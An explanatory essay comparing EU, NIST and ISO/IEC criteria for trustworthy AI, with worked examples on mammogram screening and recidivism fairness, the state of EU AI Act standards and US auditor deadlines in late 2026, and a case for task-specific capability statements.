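The European Commission's expert group on AI presented its guidelines in April 2019. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines also set out seven requirements, listed in full in Altiorem's online library entry *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, and provide a checklist for putting them into practice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the checklist is mainly for those who develop and deploy AI, so an operator who only receives a system's advice isn't its intended reader.

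The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats the first, being valid and reliable, as a necessary condition of trustworthiness.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) cover trustworthiness in many separate documents. A 2022 specification defines terms such as accuracy and safety, and NIST quotes several of its definitions. Other documents each cover one quality. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, reports 44 published standards from the two organisations' joint committee on AI and 48 more in development. The table's last column draws on the 2022 definitions and the main standards in that data sheet.

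| Subject | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | "Valid and reliable" | Definitions of accuracy, reliability and robustness; a series on the robustness of neural networks |
| Safety and security | Part of the same requirement | Two characteristics, "safe" and "secure and resilient" | Definition of safety; a series on functional safety in development |
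| Human oversight | "Human agency and oversight" | No characteristic of its own | Guidance in development |
| Privacy and data | "Privacy and data governance" | "Privacy-enhanced" | A series on data quality; no main AI standard on privacy |
| Transparency | One requirement, which includes explanation | Divided between "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" | Separate documents on transparency and on explainability |
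| Fairness | "Non-discrimination and fairness" | "Fair, with harmful bias managed" | A specification on treating unwanted bias |
| Accountability | A requirement of its own | Joined with transparency | No main standard by that name, but one on how organisations manage AI |
| Environment and society | "Environmental and societal wellbeing" | No characteristic of its own | A report on sustainability; guidance on societal concerns in development |

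Some of the differences are only in the headings. For example, NIST discusses human intervention under safety, and the ISO/IEC definition of safety it quotes covers danger to the environment. But headings matter once companies report against them. NIST separates transparency (what happened in the system) from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision, and what the output means to the user). The EU group puts explanation under transparency, so a company could be transparent in NIST's sense and still fall short of the EU group's transparency requirement.

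The lists also lack numerical thresholds. ISO/IEC defines accuracy by how close results come to the true values, so a tester knows what to measure but not how close the results must be. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

### The case for common criteria

A hospital that wants to buy a mammogram program might hear from three companies. One reports that its program found 90 percent of the cancers in a test. Another reports that 8 percent of the women its program flags turn out to have cancer, and the third reports that its program does as well as an average radiologist. All three claims could be true of the same program, so the hospital can't use them to choose among the programs. It could compare them if every company had to report the same measures from the same test.

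Auditors and regulators also lack common criteria. A company that writes the criteria for its own audit can choose ones it already meets, and a regulator can hardly treat competitors alike if each defines reliability differently. Consumer groups want common requirements too. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes how the consumer organisation ANEC pressed for clear requirements from the beginning.

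Common criteria for trustworthiness could be useful even though AI programs do different jobs in different places. Cars are also used in different ways, and few drivers get exactly the official fuel consumption figure, but a buyer comparing two cars can usually tell from the figures which will burn less. Common criteria might rank AI programs in the same rough way. Such a ranking would help people choose a program, but it would be less useful for calibrating trust, which requires knowing how trustworthy a program actually is and not just how it ranks. Similarly, a driver who plans a long trip around the official fuel figure may run out of fuel.

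Researchers at two US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, and at Virginia Tech have designed a common scale with calibration in mind. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, score an AI system on five dimensions:

- how well its developers have characterised its performance
- how well they have measured its bias and robustness
- transparency
- safety and security
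- usability, which neither the EU group nor NIST has as a heading

Each dimension is always scored for a particular target task, on four levels from "not addressed" to "comprehensive". For performance, level 1 means that nobody knows how well the system does. Level 2 means that someone has measured its performance on a similar task. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the target task, with some estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 adds, among other things, a measurement of how well people do their own work with the system's help. The general benchmark that Ding and colleagues used to estimate their chatbot's trustworthiness would reach level 2 at most.

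The performance levels describe how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. A program that thorough testing shows to be right 60 percent of the time could reach level 4, while one that scored 95 percent in a single test on a similar task would stay at level 2. This makes sense for calibration, because an operator can match her trust to a well-established 60 percent but would have to guess how far to trust the other program. The level is a poor guide to which program to buy, though, and Steinmetz and colleagues intend it to accompany performance figures.

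The model is more a common format than a set of common criteria. Steinmetz and colleagues accept that a criterion, or even a whole dimension, may be vital for one task and irrelevant for another. In their example, a nuclear nonproliferation analyst and a curious student need different things from a system. They demonstrate the model on two system-task pairs, which shows that people can fill in the table. Testing whether the scores improve calibration would take an experiment comparing operators who see them with operators who don't.

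They also found little agreement in earlier work when they compared twelve accounts of what trust depends on, including Mayer and colleagues' model and the EU guidelines. The most common factors, reliability and transparency, appeared in seven of the twelve, and fairness in two. This is partly because some of the accounts concern trust between people or older kinds of automation, where researchers were not asking about biased training data.

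### Different tasks and different values

A system is trustworthy only with respect to some contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and a general criterion leaves the contract out. The European standards committee seems to have met this problem. An earlier plan for its "AI trustworthiness framework", described in another data sheet from Portail Qualité, had a part on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the framework's three parts covered logging, transparency and human oversight, while accuracy appeared in separate European and ISO/IEC drafts on kinds of task, such as computer vision and language processing. The makers of almost any system can keep records and let people intervene, but its accuracy, which operators most need to know, depends on the task.

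Even general requirements need adapting to each case. The draft on logging combines such requirements with a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications, according to its entry from the German standards institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

People who agree about the task and every figure can still disagree about the threshold at which a program should flag an image. For example, a program with two settings might be tried on 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. The cautious setting finds 45 of the cancers and recalls 900 healthy women for tests, while the other finds 40 and recalls 500. The cautious setting therefore leads to 80 extra recalls for each extra cancer it finds. A patient who thinks finding one more cancer is worth 100 needless recalls will prefer it. A hospital manager who would accept only 50, perhaps because the clinic is already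 full, will prefer the other. More testing won't settle their disagreement. NIST notes that analysing trade-offs can show how large they are, but that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

Standards bodies have differed in a similar way. ETUC (2024), a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the European committee declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The European standards have to support a law that protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which a standard written for companies worldwide has no particular reason to do.

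### When the test doesn't resemble the clinic

NIST advises testers to measure accuracy on realistic cases that represent the expected conditions of use. That is hard to do with one common test because those conditions differ between users.

The chance that a flagged patient has cancer depends on how rare the disease is, as well as on the program's error rates. A program might flag 90 percent of women with cancer and 10 percent of women without it. On a test set of 500 images with cancer and 500 without, it flags 450 with cancer and 50 without, so 90 percent of its flags are right. In a screening clinic where 5 women in every 1,000 have cancer, it flags an average of 4.5 women with cancer and 99.5 without for every 1,000 screened, so only about 4 percent of its flags are right. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but a radiologist who took the test's 90 percent as the chance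 that a flagged patient has cancer would trust the flags far too much.

Testers include many cancers because they need enough to measure how often the program finds one. The remedy is to publish the two error rates so each clinic can work out what a flag means for its own patients. The error rates can also shift, as the dense tissue example showed, but not simply because cancer is rarer.

A fixed test also gives companies a target. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while the test ran. An AI company can get misleading results without cheating, though to a lesser degree. If it builds many versions of a program and always sells the one that scores best on the common test, it will gradually fit the program to the test's images, and the score will rise faster than the program improves.

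### Two groups, one program

Some criteria conflict even when everyone wants the same thing and has perfect data. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017 for programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. People might reasonably expect a fair program to treat two groups of defendants alike in three respects:

- **Precision**, the share of flagged people who do reoffend
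- **Miss rate**, the share of those who reoffend whom the program failed to flag
- **False positive rate**, the share of those who don't reoffend whom it flagged anyway

Call the share of a group who reoffend p (the base rate), the precision V and the miss rate M. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the program correctly flags pN(1 − M) of them. These correct flags make up a share V of all its flags, so the wrong flags number pN(1 − M) × (1 − V)/V. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives:

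False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. The only exceptions are extreme ones, such as a program whose flags are never wrong. Here are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a precision of 80 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent:

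| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by letting the second group's rate rise to 20 percent while keeping the miss rate the same. The program would then flag 160 people in that group wrongly and 160 correctly, so its precision there would fall to 50 percent.

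Equal precision is convenient for a judge who receives the program's advice, because a flag is right 80 percent of the time in both groups. She should still trust the absence of a flag differently, since it is right for 400 of the 500 unflagged people in the first group (80 percent) and 760 of the 800 in the second (95 percent). With equal error rates, she would also have to trust flags differently, at 80 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other. Her trust can be perfectly calibrated under either arrangement, so she can't use calibration to decide which one is fair. A defendant who is wrongly flagged has good reason to care about the false positive rate, but that rate doesn't directly measure how far the judge should believe a flag.

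A legislature could create a common rule by choosing one of the three tests and requiring it everywhere. That might be worth doing, but people who preferred another test would still think the program unfair. They might also dispute the base rates, because courts usually know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime, and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

Criteria other than fairness also conflict. NIST notes that privacy-protecting techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and that organisations may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. It also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If so, a gain in accuracy may not make up for a loss of privacy, and it would be a mistake to add up the scores for each characteristic.

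### Acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these disagreements by regulating risk. It bans a few uses of AI, places requirements on those it classes as high-risk and places far fewer on other uses. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that this approach equates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU adopted a "simplistic conceptualization of trust" and is overselling what the law can do. In the 2022 version of the paper, Laux and colleagues warn that the public's trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use. Such a mismatch would matter by the EU's own standards, because the proposed law was supposed to increase trust in AI by regulating its risks, so that more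 people would use it (The Regulatory Review, *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, 2023).

A decision aid can pose an acceptable risk without deserving an operator's trust. Once a regulator sets a threshold, a risk is either acceptable or not, but capability comes in degrees. If the threshold for some kind of aid were 75 percent accuracy, aids that are right 80 percent and 95 percent of the time would both pass. An operator who is right 85 percent of the time on her own should generally follow only the more accurate one. Trust based on the approval alone would have poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, because it would not distinguish between the two aids. The regulator may also accept a risk because of benefits to other people, which gives the person bearing the risk little reason for trust.

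Defenders of the Act can reply that a law has to draw a line somewhere and that a minimum standard is useful even if it measures nothing above the minimum. Staircase inspections, for example, make people safer even though a staircase can only pass or fail. Keeping the worst systems off the market also limits the harm from an operator's misplaced trust. On this view, the Act uses "trustworthy" to state an aim, not to measure anything. *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, a later critique, gives this reading some support by describing the Act as a political statement as well as a regulatory milestone. The reply is a good defence of the rules, but not of the word "trustworthy", because a radiologist who hears that her program meets the requirements for trustworthy AI could easily take that as information about how well it reads mammograms.

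### Standards and audits in December 2026

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A high-risk system that conforms to one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest.

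That standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to build, check and maintain its AI systems. Good procedures make proper testing more likely. But CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard isn't specific to any sector, so it can hardly specify how many tumours a mammogram program should find. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission had not yet requested standards by October. It points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

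The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A mammogram program normally belongs to the second group because it is a medical device.

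How the standards are developed has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. Openness matters more here than it might for a standard on plugs, because a committee that decides which measure of bias a company must use is choosing between the interests of different people, and they can't object to a choice they never hear about.

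In the United States, NIST is revising its framework, and the White House has turned to auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI in September 2026 and in December agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the main deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for its controls, and its board should aim to have an independent committee review its compliance.

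The auditors could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, in which case two favourable audits may not mean the same thing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. They are worth auditing, but a radiologist won't learn from the audit how often a program is right about a mammogram.

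### Claims an operator can use

An operator doesn't need a general definition of trustworthiness to calibrate her trust. She needs a statement of what a named version of the aid can do, on a named task, for a named population. For the updated mammogram program in the earlier example, it might read:

*Version 2, at its standard setting, found 60 of 100 cancers in women with dense breast tissue and 395 of 400 in women with fatty tissue. It flagged 8 percent of healthy women in each group. All the women were attending routine screening, and the images came from one model of scanner.*

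The number of cases matters as much as the percentages. Finding 60 out of 100 cancers is consistent with a true detection rate of about 50 to 70 percent, so a radiologist shouldn't treat 60 percent as exact. She also needs the figure for healthy women, because it shows how often the program raises a false alarm. She needs the version number to check whether the statement still applies to the program she is using.

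She can use these figures to work out what to expect at her own clinic. If 5 in every 1,000 of her patients with dense tissue have cancer, the program will correctly flag 3 of them on average and wrongly flag about 80 others, so a flagged patient has roughly a 4 percent chance of cancer. At a clinic with older patients, where 10 in every 1,000 have cancer, the chance is about 7 percent. The two radiologists should therefore trust the same flag to different degrees, and both can work out how much from the same published statement.

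Statements like this could also meet much of the need for common criteria within a single field. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for frameworks specific to each sector. Radiologists could agree that every company selling a mammogram program must report the same error rates for the same kinds of tissue, and the hospital with three offers could then compare them. Radiologists, patients and managers would still have to argue about how many needless recalls are acceptable for each extra cancer detected, but they would start from figures they all accept.

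The hospital can also check a statement of capability against its own records. If they later show that version 2 found only 40 of 100 cancers in dense tissue, the hospital has strong evidence that the company's figure doesn't hold for its patients. No record could show as clearly that a company was wrong to call its program trustworthy.
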